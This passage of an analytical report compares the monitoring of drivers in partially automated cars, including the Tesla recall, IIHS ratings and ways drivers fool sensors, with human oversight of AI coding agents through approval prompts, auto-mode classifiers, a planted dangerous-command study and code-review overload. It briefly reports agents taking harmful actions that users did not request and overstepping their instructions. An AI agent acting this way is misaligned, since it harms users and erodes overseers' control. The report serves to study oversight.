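None of the five items necessarily made the car check for attention sooner during an ordinary motorway drive. NHTSA's test centre drove cars with and without the update while the cabin camera was covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The test was preliminary and did not show whether the update made a difference when the camera could see the driver. But in a car that relied on torque alone, a driver who had learned when to nudge the wheel could probably carry on as before.

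Tesla also made two changes outside the recall, through separate updates meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall, so it asked why Tesla had not treated the updates as part of the remedy. This matters legally because a carmaker must report a safety defect and tell owners when it fixes one, but it can release an ordinary software improvement whenever it likes.

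### Two million updates and twenty crashes

On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to find out whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists the agency's concerns, including the remedy's optional and reversible changes and the results of NHTSA's preliminary tests. NHTSA had also identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads, and five followed accidental steering overrides. None had a reported injury.

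By then, Tesla had updated most of the cars. Its first quarterly report listed 1,821,966 updated cars, or 90% of the total. By the January 2026 report, the number had risen to 2,007,492 of 2,031,220, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The completion rate is very high because the cars receive the software automatically or with little effort from their owners. It measures how many cars have the update, not whether their drivers pay more attention.

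The 20 crashes are also inconclusive. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the same three categories in the year to August 2023, or roughly 18 a month. The 20 crashes came in the first four and a half months after the recall, which is fewer than five a month. Someone defending Tesla could call this a fall of about three quarters.

That conclusion would be much too generous to Tesla. Cars received the update over several months, so many had it for only part of the period. NHTSA's count was also preliminary and may have missed crashes reported later. Neither count is adjusted for miles driven, and NHTSA may have sorted the crashes more thoroughly in the earlier investigation. The 20 crashes do show that the remedy did not eliminate any of the three types of crash, though it was not reasonable to expect that it would.

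NHTSA asked Tesla for the data that a better comparison would need. It wanted the weekly mileage driven with Autopilot on, given separately for cars with and without the remedy, and the details of every crash. If cars with the update had *c*₁ crashes in *m*₁ miles and cars without it had *c*₀ crashes in *m*₀ miles, the ratio of their crash rates would be

(*c*₁ / *m*₁) / (*c*₀ / *m*₀).

A ratio of 0.7 would mean 30% fewer crashes per mile with the update. Comparing cars with and without the update in the same weeks would remove the effect of the seasons, and this would be possible for a while because cars got the update gradually. But owners who delay an update may drive differently from those who install it at once. By spring 2024, only about a tenth of the cars lacked the update, and that group would have so few crashes that the ratio would be very uncertain.

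In the letter, NHTSA also asked for weekly counts of wheel warnings, strikes and suspensions, which would be as easy to misread as the alert log in the month-long study. It asked how long before each collision the last alert had come. If most crashes with the new software still happened to drivers who had received no recent alert, the update would not have closed the gap that the original investigation found.

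NHTSA set a deadline of July 2024 for Tesla's answers, but as of October 2026 it does not appear to have announced a result or closed the query. Little can be inferred from the delay alone, since NHTSA took until July 2026 to close a preliminary evaluation it had opened in 2022, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Closing the query might not answer the question either. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that when NHTSA ended an inquiry into Tesla's remote parking feature in April 2026, it stressed that the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

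Outsiders have little chance of measuring the remedy's effect. American carmakers must report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* says that in two recent cases Tesla had blacked out the crash description and the software version as confidential business information. Without the version, a researcher can't tell whether a crashed car was running Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, let alone which attention check its driver had to pass.

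### Changes since the recall

Tesla was considering giving drivers fewer reminders while NHTSA was investigating whether it gave them enough. In January 2023, Bishop reported in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had agreed with a customer who wanted the company to drop wheel reminders for drivers with more than 10,000 miles in Full Self-Driving. Musk said an update was coming, and NHTSA looked into the possible change.

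Reminders annoy drivers who are already watching the road, so there is a case for sparing those who have proved reliable, but mileage is a poor way to identify them. Volunteers in the month-long studies became less attentive as they gained experience, and a driver with 10,000 uneventful miles has more reason than a beginner to trust the car.

In later versions of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla made the cabin camera its main check on drivers' attention and relied less on the steering wheel. Many drivers now say the systems let them take their hands off the wheel for long periods, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, but Tesla has said that both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. A driver who can go for miles without touching the wheel or getting a reminder will reasonably conclude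 that the rule is not serious.

The effect of switching from wheel-based to camera-based driver monitoring is hard to assess, partly because NHTSA excluded Full Self-Driving from the system it asked Tesla about in RQ24-009. Even if NHTSA found that the 2023 remedy improved Autopilot, that would not show whether Tesla's newer and more capable system keeps its drivers attentive.

NHTSA is examining Full Self-Driving separately. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of 2.9 million cars after reports of traffic violations and crashes, and in March 2026 it upgraded another, covering 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis. The second investigation examines whether the system detects when visibility is too poor for it to drive and warns the driver. A driver who has stopped watching the road depends on such a warning, as in the crashes with emergency vehicles.

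Tesla has also added a drowsiness warning. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a message that tells a driver who seems sleepy to stay focused while using Full Self-Driving. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the US Congress who had written to the transport secretary about videos of sleeping Tesla drivers, objected that this could encourage tired people to switch the system on. Automatic steering may well make a tired driver safer for the next minute, but a warning that directed him to the nearest place to stop would help him more over the next hour.

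## How drivers defeat the checks: tests, ratings, surveys and videos

A driver asleep in a moving Tesla may have fooled the camera, the camera may have failed to detect his closed eyes, or he may believe the car can drive without him. Someone in the next lane couldn't tell these cases apart, but a carmaker would have to deal with each of them differently.

Some drivers satisfy the check while paying no attention. In the month-long study, the Tesla drivers who nudged the wheel at each reminder gave the input the system required. They faked nothing, so a rule against cheating would not affect them. The carmaker has to require better evidence of attention, such as a longer look at the road before the timer resets.

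Other drivers fool the sensor by giving it a false signal or blocking its view. A stricter time limit on the same sensor barely helps, because an object that imitates a hand can stay on the wheel indefinitely. The carmaker can add a different kind of sensor that the driver would also have to fool, and regulators can act against companies that sell devices made to fool the sensors.

Drivers can also misunderstand what the car can do. Some of the Volvo drivers who hit the rubbish bag were watching it and expected the car to brake. A better attention sensor would not have helped them, since they were already looking in the right place. They needed to understand the car's limits better, and that understanding depends on the car's name, its advertising and how it behaves on the road.

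A driver who thinks the car can drive itself may fool the sensor because its reminders seem pointless to him. Correcting his belief might therefore stop him from doing so. If the carmaker only makes the sensor harder to fool, the driver will still believe that the car can drive itself.

### An empty driver's seat

In April 2021, engineers at Consumer Reports (2021), an American product-testing organisation, got a Tesla Model Y to drive on Autopilot with nobody in the driver's seat. They put an object on the steering wheel in place of the driver's hand, and the car drove up and down a half-mile lane repeatedly without giving a warning. They ran the test on a closed track, at no more than 30 miles (48 kilometres) an hour, with safety crews standing by.

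The check therefore failed to establish even that a driver was present, which is much easier to detect than whether the driver understands the situation or is ready to act. Jake Fisher, who ran the test, said that the car "couldn't tell if there was a driver there at all". Yet the car already measured the weight on the driver's seat to control airbags and seat-belt warnings, and Consumer Reports suggested that Tesla also use this measurement to stop Autopilot from running with the seat empty. This would be a cheap fix for a rare kind of misuse, but it would not detect a driver who had fallen asleep in the seat.

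Two trained testers who knew the car extremely well set out to defeat the check, so their success shows that deception was possible but not that it was common. Consumer Reports tried this only with its own Tesla, so the demonstration also doesn't show that Teslas were unusually easy to fool. One of the testers thought other makers' cars might be open to the same abuse if they did not monitor the driver.

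A company sold Tesla owners a "nag reduction device" that stopped the car from warning drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) announced a cease and desist letter to the company. NHTSA had authority over the device because it regulates accessories as motor vehicle equipment. It told the company to certify by 29 June 2018 that it had ended all marketing, sales and distribution in the United States. Such a letter can take a product off the market, but it can't stop drivers from using a household object for the same purpose.

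Requiring evidence from several sensors makes deception harder but causes more false alarms. Suppose a car has three sensors, each of which fails to recognise an attentive driver 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all three must confirm that the driver is attentive, the car will wrongly classify an attentive driver as inattentive about 3% of the time.

When the camera cannot detect the driver's eyes, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) checks for torque on the steering wheel instead, so a driver who hides their eyes may face an easier check. Tesla could remove the incentive to hide them by making the system unavailable until the camera can see the driver's eyes again. But then people whose ordinary sunglasses block infrared light couldn't use the system while wearing them.

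### Forty-three videos of sleeping drivers

NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the member of Congress who objected to Tesla's drowsiness message, cited the count in a letter to the transport secretary on 9 September 2026. Some drivers told NBC News they had evaded the cabin camera, according to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026).

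Krishnamoorthi asked what data NHTSA had collected on drowsy and inattentive drivers, and whether it had evaluated how the camera performs when something blocks its view. He also asked what findings would lead NHTSA to treat Tesla's driver monitoring as a safety defect. That is probably his most useful question, because an answer would give Tesla and others a standard to test the cars against. He requested a reply by 30 September. Claims Journal, an insurance news site, reported that Tesla and the two government bodies did not immediately comment on the letter.

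The videos do not tell us how often Tesla drivers fall asleep. If *N* drivers fell asleep and a share *s* of these episodes ended up in NBC's collection, the number of videos is

*N* × *s*.

An episode was included only if somebody filmed it and posted the video, and a reporter found it. Nobody knows what share of episodes that is, so the problem could be rare or extremely common. The 43 videos would represent 4,300 episodes if one in 100 was included, but 4.3 million if one in 100,000 was.

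It is just as hard to tell whether the problem is growing. There were 17 videos in about eight months of 2026, compared with 26 in all the earlier years, but more drivers may have been using Full Self-Driving, and people may have deleted some of the older videos. Filming has also become a pastime, which could raise the count even if no more drivers were falling asleep. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while the car drives.

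*43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that NBC also found 13 cases in which drivers were fined for dangerous use of the system. However, the number of fines depends on where police are looking.

Individual videos can mislead too. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* describes a video of a driver napping with his shoes off and his feet up, which "plays partly like a stunt". In another case, Carscoops, a car news site, could not establish whether the driver was using Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, so we don't know which attention check failed. Teslarati, a site that covers Tesla, reports that a motorist followed an apparently sleeping woman for more than fifteen minutes on a Californian motorway. It says she was awake when the highway patrol caught up, but she might have been awake all along, or the commotion might have woken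 her.

Electrek's *Tesla drivers are getting caught sleeping on Autopilot* rightly notes that people fell asleep at the wheel long before Autopilot existed. But in an ordinary car, a sleeping driver soon drifts out of the lane, so there is little time to film him. Videos of sleeping drivers will therefore mostly show people using automation, even if automation doesn't make people more likely to fall asleep.

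One genuine video of a sleeping driver is enough to show that the check can fail. The driver slept long enough for somebody to notice, take out a phone and record him, and the car did not wake him in that time. Such a video can help engineers find gaps in the monitoring, but it doesn't show how many drivers the monitoring misses.

Tesla could estimate the frequency by taking a random sample of drives and counting how often the driver's eyes stayed closed for three seconds or more, which Euro NCAP treats as sleep. It would also have to report how often the camera had no clear view of the eyes, because the count would otherwise miss drivers who blocked the camera. Privacy is another obstacle. Camera data leaves the car only if the owner has enabled data sharing, according to 2021 release notes quoted by Consumer Reports. Owners who sleep at the wheel have a good reason to keep sharing off,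 so the sample could undercount them.

### How IIHS rated 14 systems

Testers can act out misuse and record what the car does. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports the results for 14 Level 2 systems from nine carmakers. None was rated good, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor.

To test driver monitoring, the engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In hands-free systems, they also held a foam block about the size of a phone. A car passes if the automation will not switch on in these conditions, or if the car gives an alert when the automation is already on. No system passed every test. Ford's system came closest. It gave immediate alerts when the engineers covered the lens or the driver's face, but it did not detect that the driver's hands were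 full. BMW's system did not react to a covered lens or face.

IIHS also set time limits for a driver who stays disengaged. Within 10 seconds, the car should warn the driver in two ways at once, for example with a sound and a message. Before 20 seconds, it should add a third kind of warning or begin to slow down, and by 35 seconds it should be slowing regardless. It should then call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers more than a kilometre in 35 seconds, so the final limit is not strict. Even so, three systems took no emergency action.

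The other criteria cover how the driver and the car share the driving. The driver should start or confirm every lane change. After a stop in traffic, the car should not set off again by itself if the driver is looking away or more than two minutes have passed. Lane centring should stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. The automation should work only when seat belts are fastened and emergency braking and lane departure prevention are switched on.

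| Criterion | Lexus Teammate | GM Super Cruise | Ford BlueCruise | Tesla Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor | Poor |
| Driver monitoring | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Attention reminders | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Emergency procedures | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Acceptable |
| Lane changes | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Resuming after a stop | Acceptable | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
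| Steering together | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Safety features | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |

Super Cruise was the only system to meet all the emergency requirements for dealing with a driver who ignores warnings. But it could change lanes without input from the driver, and its lane centring switched off when the driver steered. It also scored poorly on driver monitoring, which is surprising because Consumer Reports had held it up to Tesla as an example three years earlier. One likely reason is that Super Cruise tracks the driver's gaze, while IIHS also wants the car to check whether the driver's hands are ready to take the wheel.

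The overall ratings are therefore a poor guide to how well a system monitors attention. BlueCruise scored higher than both Teammate and Super Cruise on monitoring but lower overall, apparently mostly because of its poor score for safety features. For buyers who want the car most likely to detect that a driver has stopped watching the road, the second row of the table is more useful than the first.

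A system can score well and still miss some inattention. IIHS gave BlueCruise's attention reminders the top mark, but in the version the NTSB documented, glancing up for a fifth of a second was enough to reset the timer. These findings can both be right because IIHS's limits apply to a driver who looks away continuously, not to one who keeps glancing up, as the driver in the San Antonio crash did.

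IIHS tested designs, and nobody has yet shown that drivers of higher-rated cars pay more attention or crash less. The ratings could still improve the cars, because carmakers follow them closely and often change their designs to score better (Fortune, 2024). Some of the fixes may need only new software.

The results are getting old, though. The two Tesla systems ran software from before the 2023 recall. In January 2026, IIHS's ratings table still listed only the original 14 systems, so it is hard to say how much the industry has improved since those tests.

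### What owners think their cars can do

To learn what drivers believe about their cars, which track tests can't show, IIHS surveyed regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist, a hands-on system from Nissan and its luxury brand Infiniti. The survey covered 604 owners, about 200 for each system, between January and November 2021, according to the news report *Many Americans treat driver assist systems like self-driving*.

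IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users. With 200 people in each group, the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot could plausibly be from 1 to 21 percentage points. The gaps between ProPILOT and the other two are far too large to be due to chance.

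Super Cruise drivers were the most overconfident, even though their system had the longest record of monitoring drivers' eyes. A camera can make a driver look at the road without correcting her belief that the car will handle whatever appears there. Super Cruise also lets her take her hands off the wheel, which she may reasonably take as a sign that they aren't needed. At the time, its television commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. Because the system works only on roads that General Motors has mapped, she may rarely see it fail.

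Monitoring could add to drivers' confidence. A driver who knows the car will alert her if she looks away too long may feel free to look away until it does. This would be behavioural adaptation to the alerts, but the survey did not test for it.

Part of the difference may come from who chose each car. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners in the survey were men, while ProPILOT owners were about evenly split. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50. People who buy a hands-free Cadillac may have wanted a car that drives itself before they tried one.

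Surveying only regular users adds another kind of selection. Suppose 1,000 people buy each of two cars, and 200 buyers of each are happy to treat it as self-driving. All the buyers of the first car keep using its automation, but half of the 800 more cautious buyers of the second find it unnerving and stop. A survey of regular users would then find 20% overconfident in the first car and 33% in the second, even though neither car had made anyone more confident. To tell whether a car's design changes drivers' beliefs or only affects who keeps using the automation, researchers could assign cars to people at random and ask about their beliefs before and after a few months of driving.

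The 2022 results could not show whether hands-free driving or the steering design mattered more, because ProPILOT differed from Super Cruise in both. A later survey of 1,260 owners, reported in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, adds Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on some roads but keeps its lane centring on while the driver steers. Researchers can therefore compare steering designs among hands-free systems, using Ford and General Motors, whose system stops steering when the driver steers, and among systems that require hands on the wheel, using Nissan and Tesla. IIHS concludes that shared steering may keep drivers engaged. The comparison reduces the problem of self-selection but does not remove it, because the owners chose their own cars.

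Drivers in the 2022 survey were fairly tolerant of the checks. Some found reminders annoying, but the vast majority of those who had received them called them helpful. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart. That is believable, since 4 of the 14 volunteers who borrowed Teslas were locked out within a month. But some of the owners had confused a lockout with a temporary suspension, so they did not know why the assistance had stopped.

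A slim majority of the owners who had been through a lockout found it irritating. But after the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents agreed that they would feel safer with them. People who have just heard a good reason for a rule tend to approve of it, so this probably overstates how much drivers would approve of lockouts on a motorway. Still, the result suggests that carmakers should explain a lockout when it happens, which would cost them very little.

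Explanations work only if they are consistent. NHTSA raised the concern in a letter to Tesla that the company was promoting Full Self-Driving to drowsy drivers, contrary to its own manuals. The agency asked whether Tesla still stood by the manuals' rule on hands and attention, and how the company reconciled that rule with its "conflicting public statements".

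## Studies of people supervising software agents

Researchers can film drivers' eyes and hands, but much of the evidence on people who supervise software agents comes from click logs, which record that someone approved an action but not whether they read it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that users approve almost every action, rarely watch an agent work and often accept flawed output after looking at it. None of these studies tested whether an attention check like the ones in cars would help.

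### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code originally asked for permission before most actions unless the user changed its settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users who had signed up since September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%.

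Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic found that users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but interruptions would rise even if people supervised no better. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt instead. If she used to refuse six requests and interrupt five turns in every hundred, and now interrupts nine, her total interventions have fallen from eleven to nine. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder draws a more modest conclusion from the same data, that experienced users grant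 agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The most experienced users are also unusual, because completing 750 sessions between September and the study's publication in February meant averaging about five a day. People who disliked or distrusted the agent had probably given up long before reaching that number, so the change may partly reflect which users stayed.

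Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Like the recordings of driver takeovers, these data leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

Few users had to watch for as long as Mackworth's observers did. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. But a session can contain many turns, and by August Anthropic was promoting automatic approval as a way to leave agents running for hours.

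Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In this respect it resembled a Level 3 car, which asks the driver to take over when it can't continue, but an agent has no reason to ask when it is confidently wrong.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier article from the company, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and described "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic thinks many users now click through by reflex. That may be true, but we can't infer it from the approval rate alone, because most of the requests may have been sound.

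Let *q* be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, *h* the share of those that she does refuse, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that she refuses anyway. Her approval rate is

1 − [*q* *h* + (1 − *q*) *f*].

Very different users can produce the same rate. Here are three invented ones, each of whom answers 1,000 prompts:

| User | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate |
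|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with an unreliable agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Careful, with a reliable agent | 5 | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% |

The second user might refuse good requests because she has changed her mind or wants to run the command herself. The third lets 29 bad actions through. To tell these two users apart, Anthropic would need to estimate *h* and *f* separately. It could ask experts to judge a random sample of requests without seeing the user's answers. Attentive users would refuse a much larger share of the bad requests than of the good ones.

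Such a sample would have to be large. On the interface that other companies use to build agents with Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, and most of those were presumably harmless. If one request in 1,000 is truly dangerous, the experts would have to judge about 100,000 requests to find 100 dangerous ones.

Timing approvals would help and would take less effort. Nobody can read a long command in a third of a second, so an approval that fast is good evidence that the user did not read it. Slow approvals are harder to interpret, because the user may have been away from the screen. Anthropic could also check whether people take longer to approve riskier commands, and how often they undo an action soon after approving it.

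Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than individual commands, which seems likely. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one to ask for a small change.

The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Drivers have to fool a sensor to silence attention reminders, but agent users can choose "don't ask again".

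### What developers say they check

In hour-long interviews in July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers what they did before, during and after an agent's work. They found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits in advance, planned the task with the agent, occasionally watched it work and reviewed the result. The researchers acknowledge that this division comes partly from their questions, but it shows how much supervision happens before the agent starts.

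One developer kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. Others broke a task into small pieces so they could test each one separately. Drivers of Level 2 cars have few comparable options. They can choose the road and set the speed, but they can't divide the journey into pieces and check each one before the car continues.

Developers who noticed a problem during a run could also deal with it more easily than a driver can. Some found it useless to redirect an agent that had gone wrong, so they stopped it, rewrote their instructions and started again. Stopping a coding agent is usually safe, though not if it is halfway through changing a live database.

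Reviewing the finished work was harder. Developers said they understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and after asking for a correction they felt they had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts. To save time, they treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd.

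Each shortcut is a proxy that can fail. An agent may depart from its plan, and a test can only catch the faults it was written to detect. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have made the same wrong assumption in both the code and the tests.

Developers also tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know, where they were least able to check its work. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A gaze tracker would have recorded almost perfect attention during that review, despite the developer's inexperience with the language.

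Light supervision was sometimes reasonable. One participant read and approved every line of code that other people's work depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. An attention check that made both read everything would waste the second participant's time.

The participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, which needed less supervision. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews are useful for learning what people do and why, but they can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

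### Plausible plans and silent defects

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The assistant wrote a plan, then carried it out one action at a time. The experiment had four conditions, which varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could approve or correct each action. In one condition, the assistant planned and acted without their involvement.

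The researchers then asked whether people trusted the plan and the execution to give a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one, and judged trust in the execution the same way. Three of the assistant's six original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted all six would have been right about only half of them.

People who got involved could repair flawed plans and wrong actions, which improved the results. But their trust did not become better calibrated, possibly because even the wrong plans looked plausible. Involvement also put a heavy mental load on people, made them less confident in their decisions and in some cases made the plan worse. Giving a supervisor more to approve can therefore have serious drawbacks without teaching them when to be suspicious.

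The choice of tasks limits what we can learn about trust. The three flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier than the three tasks with sound plans, so we cannot tell whether participants were reacting to a bad plan or to a risky task. Participants also had no real money at stake, and the assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that was already old by 2025. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

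*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a more recent experiment on mistakes of that kind. In it, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, physiological signals and actions, and asked them about their own supervision. This let the researchers compare how well participants thought they had checked the work with what they had caught.

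Participants who missed silent defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it.

Suppose an agent writes a program to calculate a shop's average monthly sales, and the program leaves out December. It runs without an error and prints a believable figure. A user who runs it once and looks at the result has made a generic check. To find the defect, he would have to work out the average for a few months by hand or count how many months the program used, and he could look at the screen for ten minutes without doing either.

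The Volvo drivers who watched the rubbish bag and still hit it made a similar mistake. The agent's user has more time than they had, but he also has to produce some of the evidence himself by testing the code. A monitor that prompted him to look at the code would not help him decide what to test.

The study had a small sample, and its laboratory programming tasks lacked the deadlines and familiarity of ordinary work. Still, it comes closest of these studies to measuring comprehension and gaze together.

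### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's planted-command study used a method similar to the threat images in airport screening. An outside research vendor ran it with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

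Testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action in the user's place, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way. It is less clear how well the figure applies to real work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted somebody's files, but people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. An independent replication on people's own projects would be valuable.

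Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a large vigilance decrement, though the later group may have contained more careless testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic could rule out that explanation by having the vendor randomize when each tester sees the dangerous command, and by comparing only testers who went on to answer at least 50 prompts.

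Even a real decline could mean that testers became more reluctant to refuse any prompt, rather than worse at recognising danger. Observers often become more reluctant in this way when signals are rare. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts at the start and 0.5% later, for example, their sensitivity (*d′*) would be about 0.93 at both times. Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell whether their sensitivity fell or only their willingness to refuse. A sensitivity of 0.93 would still be poor, well below the 2.5 of the airport screener in the earlier example.

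Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own settings. If people reserve manual approval for work on live systems, those sessions will contain more serious harm even if the approvals help. A model graded the harm, which is another possible source of error.

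There is some evidence that people catch dangerous agent actions in their own work. When Anthropic first tested auto mode, it collected 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. In some, an employee had refused the action, while others were discovered only afterwards. Because Anthropic drew the cases partly from these refusals, they can't show what share of such actions people catch. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the cases, or about nine, and Anthropic warned that the classifier should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

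### More code than reviewers can read

A driver supervises one car and encounters hazards at a limited rate, but someone who reviews agents' finished work may have a queue that grows whenever the agents get faster.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before adding them to the shared code. The researchers analysed 196,212 of these requests and their reviews.

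By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% were labeled as AI-written. It had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so there were about twice as many requests per reviewer. The share of requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

These percentages give the impression that people reviewed less, but the total amount of review rose. We can estimate what happened to every 100 pull requests in the earlier period and the 310 that replaced them:

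| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

The figures are approximate, because the baseline periods may differ slightly. Requests with written comments increased by about two thirds, only a little faster than the number of reviewers. This agrees with the finding that the median reviewer wrote comments on about three requests a month throughout. Reviewers seem to have done as much detailed work as before and approved much of the rest without comment. The number of changes with no human reviewer rose ninefold.

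Like a click on a permission prompt, an approval without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change. The reviewer may have read it and found nothing wrong, but the median request had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so reading everything would have taken considerably more time.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. One explanation is that automated reviewers, which covered 84% of requests by the end, caught enough of the errors. Another is that fewer people were reading the code, so fewer noticed its errors. Developers reverse a faulty change only if someone discovers the problem, and some problems appear too late for the study to have recorded them.

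The company was also a favourable place to try this because it had many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools. Its engineers' workload may have grown more than at most companies, and its automated review may have worked better.

Surveys suggest that the pressure is common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace. People with the longest queues have the most reason to adopt the tools, so this finding does not show that the tools are useless. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers described careless AI-written submissions from newcomers as at least a minor issue, and 25.9% called them a major problem.

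One response is to give up on human review. *Level Up!* reports that StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that code "must not" be reviewed by humans. A company that does this openly at least knows that it depends on its tests and automated checks. If a reviewer instead approves fifty changes without reading them, the record makes it look as if a person checked the code.

### Attention checks for agent users

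An approval prompt depends on what the machine is about to do, unlike a car's attention reminder. A simple response satisfies both, but the planted-command study shows that this response may mean little.

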